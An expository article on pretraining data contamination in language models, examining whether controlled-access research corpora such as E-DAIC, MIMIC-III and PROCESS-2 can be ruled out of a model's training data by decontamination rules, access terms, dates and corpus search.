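# Pretraining Data Contamination in Large Language Models: When Controlled-Access Research Corpora Can and Cannot Be Ruled Out

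## How research data ends up in a language model's training text

Pretraining data contamination is the presence of evaluation data, or something derived from it, in the text used to train a language model. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text, and researchers then test it on items whose answers they already know. If the training text included those items, the model can score well by recalling them, and the score then overstates how well it would do on new cases.

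Most research on contamination deals with public benchmarks, which are test sets that anyone can download. Controlled-access corpora, which holders release only to researchers who apply and agree not to pass the data on, are a harder case. A researcher who tests a model on such a corpus would like to argue that the model cannot have been trained on it, since it was never on the public web. The strength of that argument depends on how developers assemble training text and where copies of the corpus go after its holder releases them.

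Two corpora come up often in such studies. DAIC-WOZ holds 189 interviews, averaging 16 minutes, between a participant and Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator in another room. According to *DAIC-WOZ Database & Extended DAIC Database*, the download page of USC ICT, which made the corpus, each session comes with a transcript, audio and facial features, and the data include extensive questionnaire responses; an extended version, E-DAIC, was used in a 2019 research competition on depression and post-traumatic stress. MIMIC is a family of hospital databases. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes a version covering more than forty thousand patients who stayed in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. This version contains measurements, laboratory results and a great deal of free text, including caregivers' notes, imaging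 reports and discharge summaries.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a graduate student publishes a project page about detecting depression from speech and quotes a few lines of an interview to show what the data look like. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the archive away, fetches the page. A developer can then use the archived copy without visiting the student's site.

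The archive holds raw web code, so the developer first has to extract the readable text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes running Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 through Trafilatura, a tool that removes menus and boilerplate and keeps the core text. This kind of extraction keeps the interview lines because they are part of the core text.

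The text is then filtered. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of this step, documenting six open models and the data behind them. The team's web pipeline identifies the language, screens web addresses, cleans the text line by line, removes personal information and filters out poor documents. The team then graded 7.75 billion web documents on three automatic quality scores and let the highest score decide each document's tier, so one good score is enough for a high tier. One of the scores rates educational value, and a page that explains a research dataset in clean prose should do well on it. The personal-information step is also unlikely to remove de-identified interview text, which has no names or telephone numbers left to find. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on a set of small models for phones,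 reports cruder filters that keep English text between 50 and 100,000 words long, which the student's page would also pass.

Deduplication is a limited safeguard because it always leaves one copy of each document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical three-stage version, in which a hash finds identical documents, a fast similarity test proposes near-identical pairs, and a slower comparison confirms them. Removing repeats lowers the number of times a model is trained on a passage, which matters for memorisation. But if a second site quotes the same interview lines in a different article, the two documents probably differ enough for both to stay. Some developers also deliberately put repetition back in. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates a schedule that drops the worst 40% of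 pages and repeats the best 5% seven times.

The developer then mixes the web text with other sources. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues) describes an early open recipe with 22 sources. By weight, the mix was 18% filtered web pages, 14% PubMed Central (free full-text biomedical papers), 9% arXiv preprints, 8% code from GitHub and 5% Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. It also included several collections of books. A full pass over the data included the biomedical papers twice. *K2-Horizon* still lists PubMed Central, arXiv and Stack Exchange among its sources. These sources may matter more than the web crawl for a clinical corpus, because people who have worked with such data write about it there.

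Newer corpora also contain text written by other models. The K2 Team trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of them grounded in documents retrieved from an index of 994 million pages of its own web corpus. Ettinger and colleagues had a model turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. A pipeline like these could paraphrase the interview lines on the student's page, or write a quiz about them, with no link to the original.

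Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens each. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly with worked demonstrations and partly by reinforcement learning, where a checker scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones. Test data can enter at any stage, but the late ones deserve more suspicion than their size suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

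### Where test data gets in

The simplest route is through a code repository, where researchers upload dataset files next to the scripts that process them and a crawler copies both. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) describes an audit of C4, a web corpus used to train several models. The audit found the test portions of several benchmarks, which the crawl had collected from GitHub.

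Derived datasets are less visible and can do more damage because they add test items in bulk. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data and found much of the contamination in existing training collections such as Flan, which puts older benchmarks into instruction templates. Many of the finds were complete validation or test splits. Removing a single reading-comprehension benchmark, DROP, required deleting more than 60,000 training examples. The search did not cover everything. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) later found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for the same model family, Olmo. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

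Papers and forum posts contain smaller pieces of research data. Qualitative studies quote their participants, methods papers print sample records, and people asking for help with a parsing error paste in the rows that caused it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly copies of a new benchmark spread through repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. It adds that even gated benchmarks may enter training data indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output. The terms of a controlled-access corpus forbid most of this, but people sometimes break them, knowingly or not.

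Contamination is hard to prevent because web collections are so large. If all 189 DAIC-WOZ transcripts were in the web collection that the K2 Team graded, they would make up about one document in 41 million, and spot checks would be unlikely to find any of them. Automatic search helps only when the developer knows what to search for, and Sainz and colleagues point out that nobody can know every dataset that researchers might later use to test a model. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. OpenAI found a bug in its removal of test data after it had finished training GPT-3, its 2020 model, and decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

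### The forms contamination takes

Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, separate cases where the training data held only the input of a test item from cases where it held the input together with its label, the correct answer. An invented example makes the difference concrete. A participant in a depression interview says:

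> i haven't really been sleeping since my brother moved out and i just sit in the kitchen until it gets light

The label is the participant's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. In this example, the score is 14. For simplicity, the line stands for a whole record. The table lists several versions that might appear in training text and the longest run of consecutive words each shares with the original.

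| Text in the training data | Form | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| The line as above, with "PHQ-8: 14" | Exact, input with label | 21 words |
| The line as above, no score | Exact, input only | 21 words |
| "Participant A7: 14" | Exact, label only | 0 |
| "I haven't been sleeping since my brother moved out, I just sit in the kitchen until it gets light." | Near-exact, input only | 10 words |
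| "He has hardly slept since his brother left home; most nights he waits for daylight in the kitchen. Score 14." | Same meaning, input with label | 3 words |
| "Desde que mi hermano se fue casi no duermo y me quedo en la cocina hasta que amanece." | Translation, input only | 0 |
| "Insomnia after a sibling moved out; moderate depression." | Summary with label | 2 words |

The first three rows are exact inclusion, where the training text contains the corpus's own text or labels word for word. The rest are derivative inclusion, which also covers excerpts, so one line quoted verbatim from a long transcript counts as derivative.

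Contamination is more serious when the training text includes the labels. In the analysis of GPT-3's training data, 94% of the items in DROP overlapped with training text, but every matching document contained only the source passage, not the questions or answers. The test supplies the passage anyway, so the developers did not regard this as meaningful cheating. A model trained on an interview without its score would be in a roughly similar position, although the same file might state the participant's diagnosis elsewhere. Sainz and colleagues regard exposure of the test labels as the worst case because it completely invalidates an experiment. They also describe a milder kind of contamination, in which the training text includes the annotators' instructions. The PHQ-8 questions and scoring rules are public, so they are very probably in any large model's training text, but they reveal nothing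 about a particular participant.

The amount of data leaked is a separate question from its form. One leaked record out of 189 can shift an average score only slightly, but a leaked folder could compromise every item. Sainz and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of the benchmark that appears in the training data.

Texts that resemble the corpus only in meaning are the hardest to classify. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever its wording. This definition suits programming problems, where two texts can pose the same task. It suits interviews less well, because a stranger's blog post about sleeping badly after someone moves out may resemble an interview but have no connection with the corpus. For interviews, the relevant question is whether the text derives from the record.

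### Removing test items by matching words

Developers try to remove test items from their training data before training, a step called decontamination. The usual method searches for word sequences that a training document shares with a test item. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which documents a training corpus translated into 36 languages, credits GPT-3 with making the practice standard.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes how the developers removed training text that overlapped with test items. Wherever a training document shared thirteen consecutive words with a test item, they cut out that run and a window of 200 characters around it. They counted any string between spaces as a word, ignoring case and punctuation. They threw away leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and discarded the whole document if the cuts broke it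 into more than ten pieces. An earlier version had deleted the whole document after a single match, which removed entire books over one quoted sentence.

The invented line has 21 words, so it contains nine runs of thirteen consecutive words. The first goes from "i haven't really" to "and i just", and each later run starts one word further on. A page that quotes the line in full matches all nine, so the rule removes the quotation. The near-copy in the fourth row of the table lacks only "really" and "and", but the longest run it shares with the line is ten words, so the rule misses it. The rule also misses the paraphrase, whose shared runs are far shorter than thirteen words, and a bare score, which has no run of words to match.

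The GPT-3 developers' original rule also ignored any run that matched more than ten training documents, because most of those runs were common phrases or legal boilerplate. It would therefore have missed a test line quoted on eleven different pages. The bug already mentioned made the filter fail on long documents such as books, which left several benchmarks almost entirely in the training data. The developers dropped those benchmarks from the paper.

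Later developers have changed the length of the run and the unit they count. Ravaut and colleagues list eight words for PaLM, fifty characters for GPT-4, ten tokens for Llama 2 and eight tokens for Llama 3. Some developers still use thirteen words or tokens. *MobileLLM-R2* reports deleting any document that shared one such run with a test item, which removed 2.3 million documents, or 0.4% of the tokens. Beam's developers delete a document only if it contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct thirteen-token runs.

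Under a percentage rule, whether a page is removed can depend on what counts as one item. If the item is the invented line alone, and each word counts as one token, a page is removed if it matches three of the line's nine runs, which takes fifteen consecutive words. If the item is a whole transcript of 1,500 words, it has up to 1,488 runs. A page that quotes the line in full matches only nine of them, about 0.6%, so it stays in.

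Searching for shorter runs catches more contamination but also flags uncontaminated text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports having to add a list of permitted phrases because its filter was removing too much. The K2 Team searches for runs of eight tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, and scores the overlap so that rare phrases count for more than common ones. That search would detect the near-copy, but the team states that it will not find a paraphrased or translated item.

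Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many duplicates string-matching rules can miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for texts equivalent to items in two programming benchmarks, had a language model judge the candidates, and then applied published decontamination rules to the pairs it confirmed. The GPT-3 rule removed 6.09% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of contest problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%. These percentages should not be applied to interviews, where a duplicate is defined very differently, but the underlying problem is the same because comparing strings cannot show that differently worded texts are equivalent. Translated duplicates can be missed for the same reason, as *MultiSynt/MT* acknowledges, and developers who translate training text on a large scale may produce them themselves.

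### Degrees of controlled access

"Controlled access" covers arrangements that vary in strictness. In the least strict, a visitor ticks a box to accept the terms and downloads the files immediately, without an identity check. Access to DAIC-WOZ is more restricted, since an applicant must sign a request form and submit it from an academic e-mail address. USC ICT gives the data only to academics and other non-profit researchers because the participants' consent doesn't allow wider sharing. For MIMIC-III, which is stricter still, Johnson and colleagues require a course in protecting human research participants and a signed data use agreement, and approval takes at least a week.

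The strictest level of access is a secure platform, where researchers run their analyses next to the data and take away only the results. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers, now mostly works this way, but for years it sent copies of its data to approved researchers.

Every access procedure except the last, the secure platform, leaves a copy of the data on the researcher's own computer. Stricter procedures reduce the number of careless people who hold a copy and make the rules harder to forget, but they don't technically prevent anyone from uploading the file to a public repository. A secure platform keeps the file off researchers' computers, but they can still export code, tables and notebooks with printed output, any of which can contain a few records if nobody looks closely.

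Strict access also makes decontamination harder, because a developer can search its training data only for test sets it holds. The K2 Team scanned for the 208 benchmarks in its registry and removed the matches for the 18 on which it reports results. To search for DAIC-WOZ in the same way, a developer would need the transcripts, which companies cannot get from USC ICT. So when a commercial developer reports that it has removed known test sets, that claim almost certainly does not cover DAIC-WOZ.

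## Deciding what has to be ruled out, and why absence is hard to certify

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) examined how far researchers can trust published results on detecting depression from recorded interviews. Part of the audit used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, to score the E-DAIC interviews. Anyone can download the model's weights, but OpenAI has not published its training text. Ishikawa and Duke therefore had to say whether that text might include the interviews without being able to inspect it.

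### The E-DAIC audit

E-DAIC covers 275 participants and includes a PHQ-8 score for each. Ishikawa and Duke gave gpt-oss-120b one interview transcript at a time and told it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis. The model estimated a score for each of the eight questionnaire items, added them up, and gave a probability that the participant was depressed, defined as a total of 10 or more. The researchers did not train the model on the interviews or the labels, and used the labels only to choose a cut-off for yes-or-no decisions and to evaluate the results.

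The model's probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.825. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed participant scores higher than a randomly chosen participant who is not depressed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 86 depressed participants and 189 others form 16,254 such pairs, and the model ranked roughly 13,400 of them correctly.

A small classifier that Ishikawa and Duke trained on the participants' words reached only 0.647, and combining it with the large model gave 0.768. The best ranking came from the large model alone, the one component with an unknown training history. This result doesn't show whether the large model did better because it had read the interviews and their scores during training, because it understands talk about sleep and mood better than a small classifier does, or because it also read the interviewer's questions,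 which the classifier did not.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't settle the matter either. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data in three sentences: trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, a filter for harmful content, and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Even the cutoff is hard to check from outside. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, estimates that the model's reliable knowledge ends in September 2023, and the model's self-reported cutoff is September 2021. The disagreement doesn't matter for E-DAIC, because researchers already had copies in 2019, before all three dates.

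### What the limitation statement covers

In their limitations section, Ishikawa and Duke write that controlled access makes "lawful exact inclusion" of the raw transcripts or labels in web-scale training data substantially less plausible than for fully public datasets. They add that they cannot audit the complete pretraining corpus and so "do not claim to certify that pretraining contamination is absent".

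A judgement about lawful inclusion doesn't cover leaks. A student who uploads the E-DAIC transcripts to a code repository breaks the access terms, but a crawler still copies the files. This is probably the most likely way for whole transcripts to end up in a web crawl.

The word "exact" leaves out derivatives. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats verbatim test items, paraphrases, source documents and later discussions of a benchmark as separate kinds of contamination, which raise scores by different mechanisms and amounts. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items lifted a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. That result comes from public benchmarks and gives no reason to expect the same jump from a few paraphrased interviews. But quoted extracts, case summaries and synthetic interviews modelled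 on real ones could still carry information about E-DAIC participants. Some of these may be lawful, such as a short quotation in a published article.

"Less plausible" is a comparison with public datasets, so it does not mean unlikely. A popular benchmark that has been on the web for years is very likely to be in a large model's training data. If its chance of inclusion were 95%, to use invented numbers, a 40% chance for E-DAIC would be substantially lower but still high enough to worry about. Ishikawa and Duke give no figure, and their only evidence is the access terms.

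The statement's last clause also mentions only pretraining. OpenAI describes a separate post-training stage that used problems from "coding, math, science, and more". That description doesn't suggest that the data included clinical interviews, but it doesn't exclude them.

Ishikawa and Duke's limitation statement leaves out a detail that helps their case. The model was not given the transcripts that come with E-DAIC. According to *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019), which describes the corpus, those transcripts came from Google Cloud's speech recognition service. They contain only the participant's side. Ishikawa and Duke wanted the questions as well, so they made new transcripts from the audio with Whisper, a different speech recogniser, and used a second program to separate the two speakers. Even if the original files were in the training data, their wording would differ from that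 of the transcripts used in the test.

How much protection this gives is uncertain. Take the invented interview line used earlier:

> i haven't really been sleeping since my brother moved out and i just sit in the kitchen until it gets light

A second speech recogniser might drop "really" and transcribe "until" as "till". The two versions would still share a run of fourteen words, and both would mention the brother and the kitchen. New transcripts make word-for-word recall harder to trigger, but a model that had linked this participant's story to a score of 14 might still recognise the story. The new transcripts do make a leaked table of labels fairly harmless on its own, because such a table would list scores by participant number and the prompt contained only the transcript.

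### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

Finding one E-DAIC transcript in a model's training data is enough to prove that some of the corpus was included. No single observation can prove that the corpus was absent, because that is a claim about every document at every training stage.

Sampling is unlikely to detect a small corpus. If the DAIC-WOZ transcripts made up one document in 41 million, as they would in the K2 Team's web collection, an inspector who read a million documents at random would have about a 2.4% chance of finding even one. A complete search works better where the developer has published the training data, but it can still miss reworded text. For most models, outsiders cannot search the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at 30 models and found that developers had reported the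 overlap between training and test data for only nine.

Proving that a text was in the training data requires either matching it to the training data itself or showing that the model reproduces something it could hardly have produced otherwise. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether it saw a text, does not meet this standard. Trusting a positive result requires knowing how often the method gives a positive for a model that never saw the text, and nobody can retrain a large model without the text to find out. They do accept planted canaries, watermarked data and the extraction of training text as sound evidence.

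Since the weights of gpt-oss-120b are public, one might hope to read absence from them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why this fails. They were studying how a company could prove that a model no longer depends on a person's deleted data. In each training step, the trainer takes a small batch of examples, works out for each one how the weights should change to reduce the model's error, and applies the average change:

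new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

Only the average gradient of a batch affects the weights. For a given weight, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 produce the same step as two with gradients of 1 and 5, because both pairs average 3. A real model has far more weights to match, but Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that came close enough for the difference to pass as ordinary numerical noise. A dishonest trainer could therefore replace every batch that contained a disputed record and present a training log that leads to almost the same model, so the weights alone don't establish whether the record was used.

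The practical threat is weaker than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that current methods cannot match the gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect the forgery. This helps anyone who has a training log to check, but it does little for a researcher who has only the finished weights, as Ishikawa and Duke did.

Real certification would need a record made during training. Liu and Sharma (2026) built such a system in *Training Witnesses*. At each update, it stores fingerprints of the weights and the data batch in a signed chain, which makes later tampering detectable. It also re-runs a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests, to check that the recorded steps happened. A verifier can then ask whether a particular piece of data went into the model. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the system added at most 19% to training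 time and 11% to memory use.

For E-DAIC this remains a distant prospect. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested is less than a fiftieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, and a developer cannot create the record after training. The data fingerprints also match only identical text, so even a perfect record would rule out only exact copies, not paraphrases or summaries.

Models that run only on a provider's servers add another difficulty, because the provider can change the model behind a name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned identifiers, and five documented a way to fix a request to one snapshot, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one described in the company's safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several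 underlying models since May 2024.

Evidence about contamination applies only to the model version that was examined. A researcher may have good reasons to think that the March version of a model was not trained on a corpus, but the June version may have had new training data. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), on fairness audits of served models, points out that an old result contains no sign that it is out of date. Ishikawa and Duke avoided this problem by choosing a model with public weights.

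### Whether the argument proves too much

An evaluation can probably still have value when nobody can certify that contamination is absent. Otherwise, almost every evaluation of a closed model would be worthless, and so would the E-DAIC audit, since public weights don't reveal the training data. Even evaluations of models with published corpora would be in doubt, because a search cannot exclude every paraphrase.

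Some researchers accept a similar conclusion. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes the language researcher Anna Rogers, who argued in 2023 that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" as far as scientific publications are concerned. Rogers wanted researchers to stop treating such models as required baselines. Rogers objected to their lack of openness and reproducibility in general, and contamination is only one part of that problem.

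In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) judge closed models in their current form unsuitable for most evaluation, mainly because versions change and hidden components such as filters and system prompts affect the output. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% within three months of 2023. Open weights solve the problem of changing versions, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data can still be a substantial confound.

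They also allow closed models in existence proofs, where one good result shows that some system can do a task. Contamination weakens this exception. If gpt-oss-120b had seen the E-DAIC labels, its AUROC of 0.825 would show only that a system can rank these 275 people. Anyone who wants to detect depression needs to know whether a system can rank people it has never encountered.

To certify that a corpus is absent from a model's training data, someone must check the complete data, or a trustworthy record of it, and let others verify the result. Calling its inclusion improbable is a lower standard, which requires only evidence that would probably have looked different if the corpus had been included. Such evidence can greatly reduce the probability of inclusion, but not to zero.

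Suppose a researcher estimates a 20% chance that a public copy of a corpus ended up in a model's training data. They search for public copies, using a method that would find such a copy 80% of the time, and find nothing. In 100 such cases, 20 would involve a copy, and the search would miss 4 of them. The other 80 would involve no copy, and the search would find nothing. Of the 84 cases where the search finds nothing, 4 involve a copy, so the estimated chance of inclusion falls from 20% to about 5%.

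A method that finds a copy only 10% of the time misses 18 of the 20. The chance then falls only to about 18%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. Tests on the model have the same weakness. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that "no evidence" can mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the audit had little power.

So the argument about absence is correct, but it rules out only certainty. An evaluation on a controlled-access corpus can still be useful if the evaluators show that contamination is unlikely and specify which kinds they mean.

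### A form to fill in before checking

A researcher should decide what has to be ruled out before looking for evidence. Otherwise they may run a convenient check, such as a search for exact sentences, and report its result as if it covered everything. The form below has five fields, with the E-DAIC audit as the example.

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the E-DAIC audit |
|---|---|---|
| Files and labels | The files the model read, other versions of the same records, and the labels | New transcripts of 275 interviews; the original E-DAIC and DAIC-WOZ transcripts; PHQ-8 scores |
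| Model version | The exact weights or dated identifier, the date of the run, and any tools | gpt-oss-120b, public weights from August 2025; one prompt and one reply per interview |
| Training stages | Pretraining, post-training, and any training by the researchers | OpenAI's pretraining and post-training; none by the researchers |
| Forms of inclusion | Exact or derivative, each with or without labels | All four |
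| Standard | Certified, improbable or unknown, for each form | Certified is out of reach; aim for "improbable" on exact inclusion; "unknown" for derivatives until someone checks |

The first field needs care because corpora overlap, and a researcher who writes only "E-DAIC" would miss how the overlap differs between its splits. The official E-DAIC training and development sets mix interviews in which a human controlled the interviewer with interviews that a computer ran alone. All 56 test participants come from the second group. DAIC-WOZ contains only interviews of the first kind, so a leaked copy of it could expose many of the 275 E-DAIC participants but none of those 56.

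The model field should list any tools the model had, because a model with web search could find a public copy during the test and score higher without any contamination of its training data. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording tool access for every run.

"Unknown" is a legitimate entry in the last field. In their own disclosure form, Angulo and colleagues ask for a reason with each "unknown": nobody outside could find out, the researcher could have checked but did not, or someone knows and is keeping it confidential. Few authors currently report this much. Angulo and colleagues found that 5% of 38 evaluation documents fully reported whether test items might be in the training data, and 21% mentioned the subject at all. These percentages are rough, because the two people who coded the documents agreed only 69% of the time on this item. Whether the training data for gpt-oss-120b includes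 derivatives of E-DAIC is unknown partly because outsiders cannot inspect the corpus and partly because nobody has reported looking for derivatives on the public web.

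## Checking dates, training corpora and developers' disclosures

Some records can change an "unknown" in the form above to "certified", and the most reliable is a date. If a developer published a model's weights in August 2025, nothing said or written after that month can have shaped those weights. The date rules out paraphrases and summaries of later material as well as exact copies, and nobody has to see the training data to check it.

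### Exclusion by date

The argument compares the age of the data with the age of the model, and it is easy to use the wrong date for either. For the data, the relevant date is when it was created, for instance when a participant spoke or a nurse wrote a note. The release date is easier to find but is weaker evidence, because transcribers, students and partner institutions may hold copies long before the release. For the model, the safest date is the day the weights became public, since anyone can keep a copy and check that it has not changed. A training cutoff is usually earlier and so would rule out more data, but it is the developer's own statement and may cover only pretraining.

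OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b and published the model's weights in August 2025. The table applies these dates to four invented datasets.

| Dataset | Could gpt-oss-120b have trained on it? |
|---|---|
| Recorded in October 2025 | No |
| Recorded in January 2025 | Not if the stated cutoff is accurate and also covers post-training |
| Recorded in 2023, first released in 2026 | Only through a copy that escaped before the release |
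| Recorded and released by 2019 | Yes, as far as dates can show |

A model that runs only on a provider's servers has no public file whose date researchers can check, so they have to rely on a dated model identifier. An undated name may refer to different models over time, so it lets them rule out only data created after the test, which is useless.

A recent speech corpus shows how a release date can mislead. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 400 people in the UK: 200 healthy, 150 with mild cognitive impairment and 50 with dementia. Each person named as many animals as possible in a minute, did the same for words beginning with P, and described the Cookie Theft picture. The corpus contains about 21 hours of speech with manual transcripts. Researchers have to apply for access and agree not to redistribute it. Because the corpus came out in 2026,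 someone testing gpt-oss-120b might conclude that the model cannot have been trained on it.

That conclusion would be premature. Pahar and colleagues call the corpus an "extension" of one that the same University of Sheffield group had prepared for a competition. Tao, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Dementia Detection Using Multiple Spontaneous Speech Prompts* that the competition data came from the same online platform and the same three tasks, and that the competing teams received recordings, manual transcripts and diagnoses to train their systems. The conference that hosted the competition took place in April 2025, four months before OpenAI published the weights.

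The competition corpus covered 197 people: 103 healthy, 74 with mild impairment and 20 with dementia. Each group is smaller than its counterpart in PROCESS-2, so all 197 could be among the 400 people in PROCESS-2. Pahar and colleagues do not state how many people are in both.

Recordings from outside the competition may also be older than the release. *CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, January 2025) reported that more than 1,600 people had completed the platform's assessment, although the team had manual transcripts for only 126 of them. The ethics approval for PROCESS-2 has a reference number from 2016. The corpus's metadata table lists each participant's age, gender and diagnosis, but no recording date. A researcher could ask the Sheffield team for the dates and test gpt-oss-120b only on people who took the assessment after August 2025.

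Although the recordings are new, a well-known dementia corpus from 1994 already used the Cookie Theft picture, so a large model has very probably been trained on text about the picture. That text may raise the model's score, but it isn't contamination because none of it derives from PROCESS-2. The date argument also fails for later models, since one released in 2027 could have been trained on a copy of PROCESS-2 that leaked in 2026.

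Dates cannot rule out contamination for DAIC-WOZ or MIMIC-III. The DAIC-WOZ interviews date from the early 2010s, and researchers could download MIMIC-III in 2016, four years before GPT-3. Almost any model a researcher would now want to test is newer than both. New labels are a partial exception. If clinicians rated the old interviews again in 2026 and kept the ratings private, a model from 2025 could not have learned those ratings. It might still know the transcripts and the original PHQ-8 scores, which would probably be close to the new ratings.

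### Searching an open corpus

When a developer has published its training data, a researcher can search it. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be slow, so tools such as infini-gram first build an index, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
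4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

The two occurrences of "the" are now next to each other at the end of the list. The tool finds the first and last match by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. Even with four trillion tokens, finding each one takes only about 42 halvings. A count of zero means the exact string does not occur in the indexed text.

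*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) reports that an infini-gram search found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in OLMo 2's training data but only 1% in OLMo 1's, so a search of one version's data reveals little about the next. One source was an educational website that had published many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations.

These percentages are estimates. The search missed some questions because websites had formatted them differently. It also counted generic questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", that could have come from other sources.

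For HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short text, Godey and colleagues used a stricter query that combined the last sentence of the prompt with the correct ending. They found at least one match for 19% of the items based on WikiHow articles. Some matches may be the original articles rather than copies of the benchmark, but either way the training data contained the answer. For DAIC-WOZ, a similar query would combine a participant's number and PHQ-8 score in the format of the label file.

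In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether language models could suggest plausible events to fill gaps in historical records. The test is fair only if the models have not read the records, so the researchers searched OLMo 2's published training set for their entire archive. It contained 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s onwards, including letters, interviews and trial transcripts. They compared every sentence in the archive with the whole training set because an existing search tool had no index for OLMo 2. They classed a document as seen if its sentences produced at least 100 matches in total, which flagged 4,499 documents, about 22%.

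Long documents reach a fixed threshold of 100 matches much more easily than short ones. The flagged documents average about 6,700 tokens and the others about 1,900. A novel could reach 100 matches through stock sentences such as "He shook his head." A letter of 60 distinctive sentences that appears in full once in the training data would produce only 60 matches and count as unseen. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they probably discarded some documents unnecessarily, but for interview transcripts, which are fairly short, missing a document that was in the training data is the more worrying error. A better rule for transcripts might be to ignore common sentences and measure what share of the rest occurs together in a single training document.

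To check the labels, Sui and colleagues had OLMo 2 continue 500 flagged and 500 unflagged documents from their first 20 sentences. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the flagged documents, with an average similarity of 0.301 against 0.278. The difference held up in several statistical tests, so the labels seem to be somewhat informative. The 22% figure is still a poor guide to how often restricted data leaks, because much of the archive had already appeared in print.

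They also searched the training data for names of people in the unflagged documents and kept only names that occurred fewer than 100 times. A name search can find a biography that shares no sentence with the archive, so it detects some derivative inclusion. It can't be used for de-identified interviews, because they contain no names to search for.

Exact search misses reworded text, as does the word-run matching that developers use for decontamination. Small changes in formatting can also hide a copy. The invented line about sleeping badly starts with a lower-case "i", so it will not match a copy on a website that capitalises it unless the researcher converts both texts to lower case. PROCESS-2 transcripts include speaker labels and pause notes such as "(2 seconds)", and a query that spans one of these will miss a copy without them. It is safer to search for several short, unusual phrases,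 each from within one utterance. The researcher should run the search on their own computer, because pasting transcripts into a public search service would probably break the access terms.

How to interpret a search result also depends on what the index covers. Developers often select their training data from a larger pool. If the index covers the whole pool, finding no matches rules out that the exact text was in the data selected from it, but a match does not prove that the text was used, because the developer may have filtered that page out. If the index covers only pretraining data, finding no matches does not rule out that the text was used in post-training. For example, the ZebraLogic test items mentioned earlier were in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data, which such an index would leave out.

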